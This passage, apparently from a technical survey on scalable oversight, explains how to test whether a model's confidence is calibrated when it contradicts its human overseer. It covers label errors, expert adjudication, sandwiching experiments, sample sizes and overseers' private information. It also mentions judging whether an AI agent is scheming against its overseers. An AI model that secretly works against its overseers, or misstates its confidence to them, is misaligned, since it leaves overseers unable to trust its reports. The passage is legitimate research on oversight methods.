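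Checks like these also exist mainly for tasks that people can specify exactly, where an overseer's mistakes are already easiest to notice. Bowkis and colleagues expect that even after a scalable oversight method has split up a hard task, some parts will remain judgement calls on which experts disagree. Their example is judging how much an experiment matters for deciding whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly working against its overseers.

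### Later outcomes

Forecasts can be scored without an expert, because the event either happens or doesn't. The evaluator records the model's probability and the overseer's belief in advance, then waits for the outcome. This works only for questions that resolve soon enough to be useful, and the overseer's decisions can affect the outcome. If a doctor treats everyone they believe to be ill, a treated patient's recovery doesn't show that the model was right to call that patient healthy.

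The overseer's decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone sees. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants its loan officer trusts. If the officer expects repayment and the model doesn't, the bank eventually learns which was right. In the opposite case, it makes no loan and never finds out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate what can be concluded from incomplete records without further assumptions. If the bank knows the outcome of 200 of the 300 cases where the model contradicted the officer, and the model was right in 150 of them, its accuracy across all 300 could be anywhere from 150/300 (50%) to 250/300 (83%). A claimed confidence of 80% lies inside that range, so the records neither confirm nor refute it.

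### Expert adjudication

When neither a check nor an outcome is available, evaluators can ask better-informed people to settle the contradictions. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* for AI systems that judge other systems' answers. They mainly studied JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and its probabilities without explanation, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In HaluEval, one of their benchmarks, a judge must decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer or the answer is hallucinated.

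From 990 items in three benchmarks, Li and colleagues took all 163 on which either judge contradicted the benchmark's label, and mixed in 20 on which both judges matched it. A member of the research team decided each item without seeing the label or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 also rated every item, and one of the paper's authors decided the 39 on which it differed from the human annotator. The results for the 240 HaluEval items were:

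| Judge | Labels | Errors | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | Benchmark | 30 | 0.070 | 0.176 |
| JEV | Corrected | 10 | 0.017 | 0.062 |
| GPT-6 | Benchmark | 32 | 0.123 | 0.245 |
| GPT-6 | Corrected | 4 | 0.010 | 0.032 |

The judges' probabilities are the same in both versions, and only 28 labels changed. GPT-6 looked worse calibrated than JEV under the benchmark's labels and better calibrated under the corrected ones. The paper's counts also imply that four of JEV's ten remaining errors were on answers the benchmark had marked as right, and these errors came to light only because GPT-6 disputed those answers. (The Brier scores here sum the squared errors for both possible verdicts, so they are twice as large as the single-probability version.)

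If we treat the benchmark's label as the overseer's belief, the audit directly measures how often the model is right when it contradicts the overseer. GPT-6 contradicted the HaluEval labels 32 times and was right 28 times. It also contradicted the labels of JudgeBench, a benchmark of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, 24 times. The adjudicators sided with GPT-6 in two of those cases and with the label in five, and reached no clear decision in the other 17. Most of a judge's apparent errors can therefore be label errors on one benchmark and not on another, so an evaluator can't assume the HaluEval result holds for a new set of labels.

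The audit's main weakness is that it covers few items on which everyone agreed. The adjudicators checked only six of the 204 HaluEval items that neither judge disputed. All six labels were right, but this is compatible with an error rate as high as 39% among the rest. The weakness matters for the agreement cell and for overall accuracy, where the judges and the labels may share mistakes, but not for the contradiction cell, because the adjudicators examined every contradiction. The adjudicators also belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the study.

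Models can help find labels that need rechecking. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the pattern of their answers. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Other screens miss more wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counted an image as mislabelled only if two AI judges agreed that it was. The judges found about two thirds of the wrong labels that a human annotator found in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images, but almost none of those in another collection, ImageNet-A. An evaluator who rechecks only the items that such a screen flags will miss the wrong labels that the models agree with.

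Whoever flags doubtful labels shouldn't also decide whether they are wrong. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which concerns picking the right dictionary sense of a word, models flagged doubtful labels, and independent experts then decided each one under a rule fixed beforehand. The corrected label followed the experts' judgement even when the models voted otherwise.

### Sandwiching

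Adjudication requires people who know more than the overseer. Sandwiching addresses a shortage of such people by using a less knowledgeable overseer. Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only evaluate the result at the end.

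Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of experts. Two groups of five people answered 100 multiple-choice questions each. One group had specialised exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the other had questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a limit of five minutes per question. Participants had help from a chatbot that often made mistakes, and they scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The researchers left out one person from each group. These two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, against 57% and 49% for the others, so they already had the knowledge that the design requires non-experts to lack.

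Such an experiment supplies the overseer's belief (the participant's unaided answer) and the truth (the expert's answer or the answer key), and the model can state its confidence, so it has everything needed to test conditional calibration. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applied the design to software development. The users could not fully specify or verify what they wanted, and an expert's evaluation served as an approximate upper limit on how good supervision could be.

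A sandwiching experiment checks answers against experts or an answer key, so errors in either can make its results wrong. It also tests only overseers who are wrong because they lack knowledge that others have. Experts may be wrong for different reasons, such as a mistaken assumption common to their whole field, and a model that has learned from their writing may share that assumption. Good calibration when contradicting a novice is therefore weak evidence of good calibration when contradicting an expert.

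Models may also have memorised public answer keys, including their errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that one leading reward model, a type of model that scores other models' answers, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a test for memorisation, in which a model that had memorised the published labels should lose accuracy on the items whose labels experts corrected. The paper concluded that the leading models agreed with the experts because of competence, not memory.

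Some questions are too broad for any single expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates accuracy using specialists who can't name the right answer but can rule out a wrong one from their own field. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model then matches the ruled-out option a third of the time, so a model that picks the ruled-out option on 10% of questions must be wrong on about 30%. With 300 questions, the standard error of this estimate (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 if experts gave full answers. The estimate is also biased if specialists tend to rule out the wrong options that models are least likely to choose.

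### Correcting for known error rates

If the people who supply the truth make mistakes at a known rate, arithmetic can remove the effect on average. Choi and colleagues adapt a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let s be the share of right answers that a labeller accepts as right, f the share of wrong answers that the labeller also accepts, and d the model's true accuracy. The labeller then accepts a share r of all answers, where

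r = s·d + f·(1 − d), so d = (r − f) ÷ (s − f).

The correction assumes that s and f are the same in every group to which the evaluator applies it. The labeller who repeats a third of the overseer's mistakes shows what happens when they are not. Over the thousand questions, this labeller accepts 720 of the model's 800 right answers and about 47 of its 200 wrong ones, so s is 0.90 and f is 0.233. Applying these averages to each cell gives:

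| Cases | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | "Corrected" accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 77% | 80% |
| Agreements | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Contradictions | 80% | 53% | 45% |

The correction recovers the overall accuracy exactly but increases the error in both cells. In contradictions, the labeller accepts two thirds of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, and with those rates the formula gives 0.533 ÷ 0.667, which is the true 80%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the labeller's error rates separately for contradictions, using a set of contradictions where the truth is already known.

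Measuring accuracy with an imperfect labeller also takes more data. With 300 contradictions and perfect labels, the standard error of the model's accuracy would be 2.3 points. With this labeller, it is 4.3 points if the evaluator knows the labeller's error rates exactly. If the evaluator estimated s from 100 contradictions known to be right, the standard error is 7.1 points, and labelling more contradictions can't bring it below 5.7. Choi and colleagues point out that a single imperfect label per answer generally can't establish accuracy at all if nobody knows how reliable the labellers are.

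A language model can do the labelling instead, with people checking a sample of its verdicts to estimate s and f. If those people also make mistakes, Choi and colleagues can correct for that too, but only by assuming conditional independence, which means that once the truth about an answer is known, the person's verdict gives no further information about the language model's. The assumption fails when, for example, the same fluent but wrong argument misleads both. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right. A person accepts all 800 plus 40 wrong ones, while the language model accepts 720 of the right ones plus the same 40 wrong ones. If their mistakes were independent, the language model would also have accepted some of the wrong answers that the person rejected. It accepted none of them, so the corrected estimates are that it accepts 0% of wrong answers and 95% of right ones, when the true figures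 are 20% and 90%. Both estimates look plausible, so the evaluator has no sign that they are wrong.

Even when the human labels are right, using a language model as a judge rarely saves many of them. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Estimating the judge's error rates would have taken fewer human labels than checking the answers directly in only six of the 56 pairings, and never with questions that included images. The saving depends on the difference between s and f. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it as the judge would have required about four times as many human labels as checking those answers by hand.

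### When experts split

All of these methods assume that each question has one right answer. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when people disagree and the majority's answer is treated as the truth. They used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people per item judged how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether the second follows from the first. They built a predictor that reproduced the vote shares exactly. Its top answer always matched the majority's, so it was 100% accurate, but its confidence averaged only about 75% because the voters were divided. Its ECE was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. Baan and colleagues proposed instead comparing the model's probabilities with each item's vote shares, which measures how well the model matches opinion.

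Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measure expected calibration error (ECE) against the answer of a randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority's answer. In an artificial example, annotators split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of cases. Adjusting the model's confidence to fit majority labels lowered its ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against randomly chosen annotators from 6.3% to 9.6%. On photographs with about 51 human labels each, an adjustment based on majority labels left an ECE of 4.3% against randomly chosen annotators, while one based on a single randomly chosen label per photograph left about 1.5%. An evaluator who wants the model's confidence to reflect annotators' disagreement can therefore make the adjustment with one label per case, provided that label comes from a randomly chosen annotator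 rather than a majority vote.

The choice between these definitions can reverse the result of a calibration test. Suppose a model contradicts its overseer 300 times at 80% confidence, and each time 70% of experts side with the model. If the majority view counts as the truth, the model is always right and looks 20 points underconfident. If the view of a randomly chosen expert counts instead, the model is right 70% of the time and looks 10 points overconfident. The evaluator has to decide before the test which of the two the model's 80% should predict.

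When people disagree about a matter of fact, the share who choose an answer isn't the probability that it is right. Tao and colleagues mention skin lesions that some dermatologists call malignant and others benign. A biopsy can usually settle such a case, and a vote of 70 to 30 doesn't mean that the chance of cancer is 70%. Where no such evidence exists, the honest course is to give a range, counting the unsettled cases first as all wrong and then as all right. Adjudicators settled two of GPT-6's 24 contradictions on JudgeBench in its favour and left 17 undecided, so its accuracy on those 24 lies between 8% and 79%.

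If a panel determines the truth, the overseer must not be on it. Suppose the overseer and two outside experts vote, and each outside expert is independently right 80% of the time. When the model correctly contradicts the overseer, the majority agrees with the model only if both outside experts are right, which happens 64% of the time. The other 36% of its valid corrections would count as errors.

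### How many contradictions a test needs

Even with perfect labels, a small sample can hide miscalibration or suggest it where there is none. The standard error of a measured accuracy d in n independent cases is

√(d(1 − d) ÷ n).

If a model contradicts the overseer 300 times and is right in 60% of those cases, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 2.8 points, small enough to establish that a model whose stated confidence is 80% is overconfident. If the evaluator splits those cases into ten confidence ranges of 30 each, the standard error is about 9 points in each range. GPT-6's score of 28 out of 32 on HaluEval is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 95%.

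Smaller errors take many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model claiming 80% is right only 75% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 530 contradictions.

Collecting about 530 contradictions takes about 1,800 questions if the model contradicts its overseer on 30% of them, but about 10,600 if it does so on 5%. Several contradictions on the same underlying question also provide less evidence than the same number on different questions, because their errors tend to be correlated. Li and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole questions when calculating their margins of error.

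The evaluator can recognise a contradiction before knowing the truth, and so can use most of the expensive labels on contradictions. Suppose there are 10,000 questions, with 500 contradictions (60% right) and 9,500 agreements (90% right), and the budget allows the evaluator to establish the truth for 600. A simple random sample would include about 30 contradictions, and their estimated accuracy would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Randomly sampling 300 contradictions and 300 agreements instead would reduce that error to less than 3 points.

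The accuracy in each group then needs no adjustment, but any overall figure does. Pooling the 600 answers gives 75%, because contradictions make up half the sample but only 5% of the questions. Weighting each group by its real share, as Choi and colleagues do for groups defined by confidence, gives the correct 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 90% = 88.5%. Its standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 for the simple random sample, a small increase that is worth accepting for a usable measurement of accuracy on the contradictions.

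The best allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of overall accuracy by sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. In this example it would assign fewer than 50 of the 600 labels to contradictions, so a design that works well for overall accuracy can leave too few contradictions to test. In simulated audits of GPT-5.5, Choi and colleagues found that dividing 200 labels equally among confidence levels gave a typical error of 4.6 points in overall accuracy, compared with 2.5 points when they divided the labels in proportion to each level's size.

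### Upward bias in small cells

Chance alone also makes calibration error calculated from cells positive. A perfectly calibrated model has a true gap of zero in every cell, but its measured gaps vary by chance, and taking absolute values stops them from cancelling. In a cell of 30 answers at 80% confidence, the average absolute gap of such a model is about 6 points. With ten such cells, the largest gap is at least 13 points in about two out of three tests. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) showed that this bias grows with the number of bins, shrinks with the number of cases, and can differ between models. A model that rarely contradicts its overseer has smaller contradiction cells, so it can look worse calibrated than a model that often does, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

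For squared gaps there is a simple remedy, which is to subtract the part that chance would be expected to contribute:

corrected squared gap = (share right − average confidence)² − share right × (1 − share right) ÷ (n − 1).

If 21 of 30 answers given at 80% confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0072. Subtracting the correction leaves 0.0028, which corresponds to a gap of about 5 points instead of 10. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) notes that meteorologists derived the same kind of estimator in 2012, and that the correction is largest in small cells with variable outcomes.

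Absolute gaps, which ECE uses, have no equally exact correction. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* offers an approximate one. The evaluator simulates new outcomes from the observed shares, measures how far the simulated error exceeds the original on average, and subtracts that excess from the original. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected error reject well-calibrated models too often. The review also notes that corrected values can fall slightly below zero. Evaluators should keep these values when averaging over cells, because replacing them with zero would bring back some of the upward bias. The signed gap needs no correction, because chance raises it as much as it lowers it on average.

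## What a failed test shows about the model

Once an evaluator has ruled out chance and bad labels, a gap between confidence and accuracy in the contradictions is real, but it isn't always caused by a flaw in the model. The overseer may have private information, which is evidence about the truth that the model's input lacks. For example, a doctor who has talked to a patient knows things that a model given only the lab results can't take into account. The gap can also appear because the model's confidence doesn't reflect something in its input, or because training distorted a confidence that used to be accurate.

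### What an ideal predictor can do

Let X be everything the model receives about the question. The ideal predictor outputs p* = P(Y = 1 | X), the true frequency of "yes" among cases with the same X. No predictor that uses only X can have a better expected Brier score.

Suppose that the overseer's belief adds nothing about the truth beyond the input:

P(Y = 1 | X, H) = P(Y = 1 | X).

The ideal predictor is then calibrated given that belief. Take all the cases where it gives "yes" 80% and the overseer believed "no". They may include many different inputs, but for each of those inputs "yes" is right 80% of the time, and by assumption this stays true when the evaluator looks only at cases where the overseer believed "no". The average over the cell is therefore 80% too. In symbols, with E[· | p*, H] for the average over a cell,

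P(Y = 1 | p*, H) = E[P(Y = 1 | X, H) | p*, H] = E[P(Y = 1 | X) | p*, H] = p*.

The second equality uses the assumption, which fails when the overseer has private information. For some inputs, "yes" is then more likely than p* under one belief and less likely under another, so even the ideal predictor is miscalibrated given the belief, unless these differences cancel out across inputs. They could cancel if, for example, the belief "yes" raised the chance of "yes" from 50% to 70% on one kind of input and lowered it from 50% to 30% on another.

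The ideal predictor is a demanding standard for some questions. Whether a number is prime depends only on the number, so P(Y = 1 | X) is always 0 or 1, and an overseer can't have private information in this sense. The same is true of a well-posed physics problem. A gap on such questions always comes from how the model uses its input, even if no existing model could use it better. Private information matters when the answer depends partly on facts outside the input, as with a diagnosis or whether a program does what the client had in mind.

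### Two judges, each right 80% of the time

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common. The model sees a clue that points to the right answer 80% of the time. The overseer sees a different clue that is just as reliable, and the two clues mislead independently of each other. Each answers as their clue suggests, and the model states 80% confidence every time, which is exactly what the ideal predictor would do with the model's clue. Over 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

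| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 640 | 160 |
| Overseer wrong | 160 | 40 |

The model and the overseer contradict each other on 320 questions (32%), and the model is right on 160 of them (50%). They agree on the other 680, and the model is right on 640 of them (94.1%). The model is therefore overconfident by 30 points when they contradict each other and underconfident by 14.1 points when they agree. Its overall ECE is 0, but its conditional ECE is 0.192.

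The independence of the errors affects only how often the two contradict each other. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they would contradict each other on fewer than 32% of questions, and if they never made the same mistake, on 40%. The model would still be right in half of the contradictions, because the two are equally accurate and the model's lead, c(2d − 1), is therefore zero. On yes/no questions, then, any model that averages more than 50% confidence when contradicting an equally accurate overseer is overconfident. A model can contradict its overseer confidently and still pass the test only if it is more accurate than the overseer.

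### Three causes with the same symptoms

The gap in this example comes from private information, but it could have other causes. Suppose the model's input contains both clues and the model ignores the second. The ideal predictor would state 94.1% when the clues agree and 50% when they conflict. Or suppose an earlier version of the model stated those probabilities, but further training taught it to state 80% every time. In all three situations, the evaluator finds the same 320 contradictions with the same 30-point gap.

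The causes differ in which other predictors could do better. The next table gives Brier scores for the model, for a checkpoint (a saved copy) from before its latest training, and for the best possible predictors:

| Cause | Model | Earlier checkpoint | Best predictor using the input | Best predictor using the input and the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
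| Ignored input | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Distortion by training | 0.160 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

*The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) uses a similar breakdown to study whether risk scores are calibrated for groups such as races and genders. Its benchmark is the best possible predictor given both the input and the group, which is always calibrated for each group. The paper splits a model's shortfall from this benchmark into three parts, due to imperfect learning, a class of models too simple to represent the best predictor from the input alone, and information about the outcome that the group carries and the input lacks. If the group is the overseer's belief, the third part is due to the overseer's private information.

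The shortfall in Brier score also limits how badly a model can fail. An average absolute gap is never larger than the square root of the average squared gap, so the conditional ECE can't exceed the square root of the shortfall. In the example, the shortfall is 0.042 and its square root is 0.206, just above the conditional ECE of 0.192. Liu and colleagues proved similar bounds for a wider range of scores, with larger constants. The bound is weak when the model rarely contradicts its overseer, because the average gap on those questions can be as large as the square root of the ratio of the shortfall to the contradiction rate. A model within 0.0025 of the best possible Brier score could still be overconfident by 50 points on the questions where it contradicts its overseer, if those make up only 1% of the total.

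### Testing for private information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests whether experts know something that an algorithm's input lacks, using pairs of cases with identical inputs. If the expert uses only the input, it is a matter of chance which case in a pair received which prediction. The test swaps the two predictions in each pair with probability one half, recalculates the expert's error, and repeats this many times. If the real predictions have a lower error than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert has information that the input lacks.

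Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which is calculated from nine characteristics such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers treated each decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time, partly because they admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing anyone. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

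The doctors nevertheless knew things that the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one had a bad outcome. In 42 of these 44 pairs, they admitted the patient with the bad outcome, which would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001). One possible reason is that doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score doesn't include. An overseer can therefore have private information despite being much less accurate than the model, so comparing their accuracy can't rule it out.

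In a special case of the test, the evaluator pairs cases by the model's prediction instead of by its full input. This version checks whether the overseer's belief adds information beyond the model's probability, whatever the reason. Running both versions helps separate the causes. If the belief adds information beyond the model's probability but not beyond its full input, the input contained usable information that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

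Matching full inputs is hard when they are long texts, because hardly any two are the same. Alur and colleagues allow pairs that are merely similar, but the overseer may then be responding to a difference that was also available to the model, and the test would wrongly indicate private information. They also warn that their method works poorly on inputs with many features. Few pairs are informative, too. With 100 pairs of patients, only six were informative, and the p-value was 0.061 even though the doctors got five of the six right. A negative result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that the overseer has no private information.

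Another approach is to control what the overseer sees. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared eight algorithms with three radiologists who saw only the same chest X-rays. All eight algorithms diagnosed a partly or fully collapsed lung in the same 148 of 500 patients. Within that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients who didn't have the condition, but missed 16% of those who did. Because the radiologists had no other information about the patients, the algorithms must have failed to use something in the images. But the study took the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, and they may make the same mistakes as the three under test.

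The same paper describes a task where the cause is less clear. People looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photo was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. Yet the people's guesses still added information to the algorithm's predictions. The people may have noticed details that the 33 features leave out, or combined the features in ways that the algorithm could not.

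### Finding what the confidence ignores

An evaluator can also look for ignored input without an overseer, by sorting cases with the same stated confidence by features of the input. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, when everyone in one half of the group might have cancer and only 20% of the other half. The grouping loss measures this spread. It is the average squared difference between the true probabilities and their average, and equals 0.16 in this example. Sorting by features gives only a lower limit on the grouping loss, because it misses differences that the chosen features don't separate.

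Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found such differences in an early language model, Mistral-7B. They asked it for the birth dates of 5,000 people and calculated its confidence from how consistent its answers were. The model was close to calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. Someone has to suspect that nationality matters before sorting by it, so they also used a decision tree to search for groups based on the model's internal representation of each question.

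A model's internal states may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, small predictors trained on those internal states, improved on the confidence models state in words. The information was typically easiest to read in the middle layers, and calibration often got worse in the final ones. To apply this to contradictions, an evaluator can train a probe to predict whether the model's answer is right and recalculate the gap with the probe's probabilities. If the gap shrinks, the model had already extracted the missing information from its input. Otherwise, the model may have failed to extract it, or the input may not contain it.

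### Comparing predictors with and without the belief

Alur and colleagues also suggest training one algorithm to predict the truth from the input alone and another from the input and the expert's prediction, then comparing the two on new cases. In the example with two clues, adding the overseer's belief lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.118 if the input lacks the overseer's clue, but doesn't lower it if the input already contains that clue.

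If the evaluator measured accuracy instead, the belief would appear worthless even when it is private information. A predictor with both clues is still right in 640 cases where they agree and in half of the 320 where they contradict each other, for the same total of 800. The belief improves only the predictor's estimate of how likely each answer is to be right. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of information by how much it could improve a particular decision. By that measure, the belief is valuable to someone who can send doubtful cases for a second opinion, but not to someone who must always choose the likelier answer.

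The comparison can't prove that the overseer's information is private, because nobody can train the best possible predictor. If the algorithm overlooks something in the input that the overseer noticed, adding the belief will help even though the input contained everything needed. An improvement shows that the belief is useful, but the evaluator still needs matched inputs or a controlled experiment to find out why.

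### Comparing checkpoints

An evaluator can find out whether training distorted a model's confidence by running the same test on checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that training on instructions and human feedback can harm calibration even while accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one model: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. The last was significantly miscalibrated, and less well calibrated than the other two. *BaseCal* (2026) similarly compares training stages of the open model Olmo2.

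These comparisons concern overall calibration. Repeating them for contradictions takes extra care because a later checkpoint contradicts the overseer on different questions. Suppose an early checkpoint states 80% confidence in 300 contradictions and is right in 240 of them. Training then makes it agree with the overseer on 100 of the questions it had answered correctly. It is right in 140 of the 200 remaining contradictions, or 70%. Its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by ten points, although its confidence and answers on those 200 questions are unchanged. The evaluator should therefore also compare the checkpoints on one fixed set of questions, such as those where the early checkpoint contradicted the overseer.

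The prompts must match too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became miscalibrated when they reasoned first. An evaluator who let only the later checkpoint reason could mistake this effect for a result of training.

### Combining predictions and deferring to people

If both the model and the overseer have useful information, one response is to combine their predictions. Nalisnick and colleagues studied how well calibrated the combined prediction remains. They assume the model and the human are each calibrated for their own way of grouping cases. The human gives a single answer rather than a probability, answering "yes" 70% of the time if they consider "yes" 70% likely.

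The best possible combination of the human's answer and the model's probabilities provably remains calibrated within the model's groups, but generally not within the human's. A person who is 60% sure and a person who is 95% sure may both answer "yes", and the combination uses only their answer, not their confidence. In a simulation with four groups for each party, the combined prediction had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 within the model's groups. Within the human's groups, the ECE was 0.090 when the two often saw the same information and 0.144 when they saw unrelated information. The combination is still calibrated conditional on the human's answer, because it uses that answer.

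Some methods, such as Kerrigan and colleagues' formula for combining the two parties' judgments, lose more than this because they assume that the parties make independent errors. If the model and the overseer are each right 80% of the time and agree, such a method gives their shared answer a 94.1% probability. That is correct if they rely on independent clues, but if both rely on the same clue, their agreement adds no evidence and the right figure is still 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that the formula miscalibrates even an ideal model when the human draws on the same input. They then combined real people's answers about images with several versions of an image classifier that differed only in calibration. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictor. In a second experiment, with skin lesions and simulated humans, the best-calibrated version did give the best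 combined predictor when the human saw only patient details and the model saw only the image.

Another response is to let either the model or the human decide each case. This avoids blending their probabilities, but it requires a rule for choosing who decides before the human has answered. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that a calibrated rule makes the best choices only if it never groups cases where the human is better with cases where the model is better. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, while a human is right on 95% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other. A rule based only on the human's average of 77.5% will always choose the model, so the team will be right 80% of the time. A rule that separates the two halves will send the first to the human and the second to the model, raising the team's accuracy to 87.5%.

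The more fine-grained the human's expertise, the more information the rule needs, until it might be able to replace the human. If the two halves differ only in something that only the human can see, no rule based on the model's input can distinguish them, and the team stays at 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining predictions is better suited than deferral to cases where the human has private information, because the human's answer reflects some of that information. Their results on deferral are purely theoretical.

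### Judging a model on a belief it never saw

Judging a model on a belief it never received may seem unfair. In the example with two clues, the model did all it could with its own clue, so a score that penalizes it for missing the overseer's clue does not measure its competence.

But the model's 80% misleads the overseer just as much whether or not the model could have known better. If the overseer switches to the model's answer in every contradiction, they correct 160 answers and spoil 160, so their accuracy stays the same. An overseer who takes the 80% at face value expects switching to raise their accuracy by 0.32 × (1.6 − 1), or 19 points.

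Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved a more general version of this. Even when a model states P(Y = 1 | X) exactly, a person can't always make the best decisions if they lean further towards "yes" whenever their own confidence in it or the model's increases. This happens because the person's confidence can vary between cases that give the model the same input X.

Combining the two opinions could be left to an overseer who knows how accurate both are and how their errors are related. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, such an overseer can work out that each is equally likely to be right when they contradict each other. But overseers rarely know how much of their evidence the model already has. Suppose the overseer is right 70% of the time and the model 80%. If their errors are independent, the model is right in 63% of contradictions. If the overseer has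 no evidence beyond what the model has already used, the model is right in 80%. The overseer sees the same 80% confidence in both situations, and knowing their own accuracy doesn't help to tell them apart. Records of past cases would, because the two would contradict each other on 38% of questions in the first situation and 17% in the second.

People often assume that an AI's information is independent of their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this habit, known as correlation neglect, in a mathematical model of people who receive advice from an AI. When the AI's information partly overlaps with the person's, weak AI advice can make decisions worse than no advice at all, because the person counts the shared evidence twice. If the 70% overseer and the model agree, the overseer would make this mistake by concluding that their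 shared answer is 90% likely to be right, when without any new evidence it is still 80% likely.

A model can also be calibrated conditional on the overseer's belief without receiving that belief as an input, if the belief adds little to the inputs it does receive. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they predicted people's incomes from census data with and without race and gender as inputs. Leaving these out made the predictions only slightly less calibrated for each group, since the other inputs carried most of the relevant information.

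However, the objection is right that a failed test isn't necessarily the model's fault. If a hospital let its doctors see patients' notes but withheld them from the model, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy would widen in cases where it contradicts the doctors, even though the model hadn't changed. Evaluators who want to rank models by their conditional calibration therefore need to test them with the same overseers and give those overseers the same information each time.

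## Models trained on an overseer's labels

Training on an overseer's labels can miscalibrate a model even when its input contains enough information to determine the truth. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the model predicts the overseer's labels. When the overseer makes predictable mistakes, the model therefore gets a lower loss by predicting those mistakes than by predicting the correct answers.

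Take a yes/no question with input X. If the model gives "yes" a probability p, its loss is −log p when the overseer's label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when the label is "no". Let h = P(H = 1 | X), the share of questions with this input that the overseer answers with "yes". The average loss and its slope are

L(p) = −h log p − (1 − h) log(1 − p)

dL/dp = (p − h) ÷ [p(1 − p)].

The slope of the loss is negative when p is below h and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = h. The formula does not include the truth Y. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 90% of questions of some kind, but the overseer answers "yes" to only 30% of them. A model that outputs the true 90% has an average loss of 1.64 (using natural logarithms), while a model that outputs 30% has a loss of 0.61, so training moves the model towards 30%. Training on the Brier score against the overseer's labels would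 have the same effect.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would end at h. A real model starts from what it learned earlier and is trained on a limited number of labels, so it may stop well short of h.

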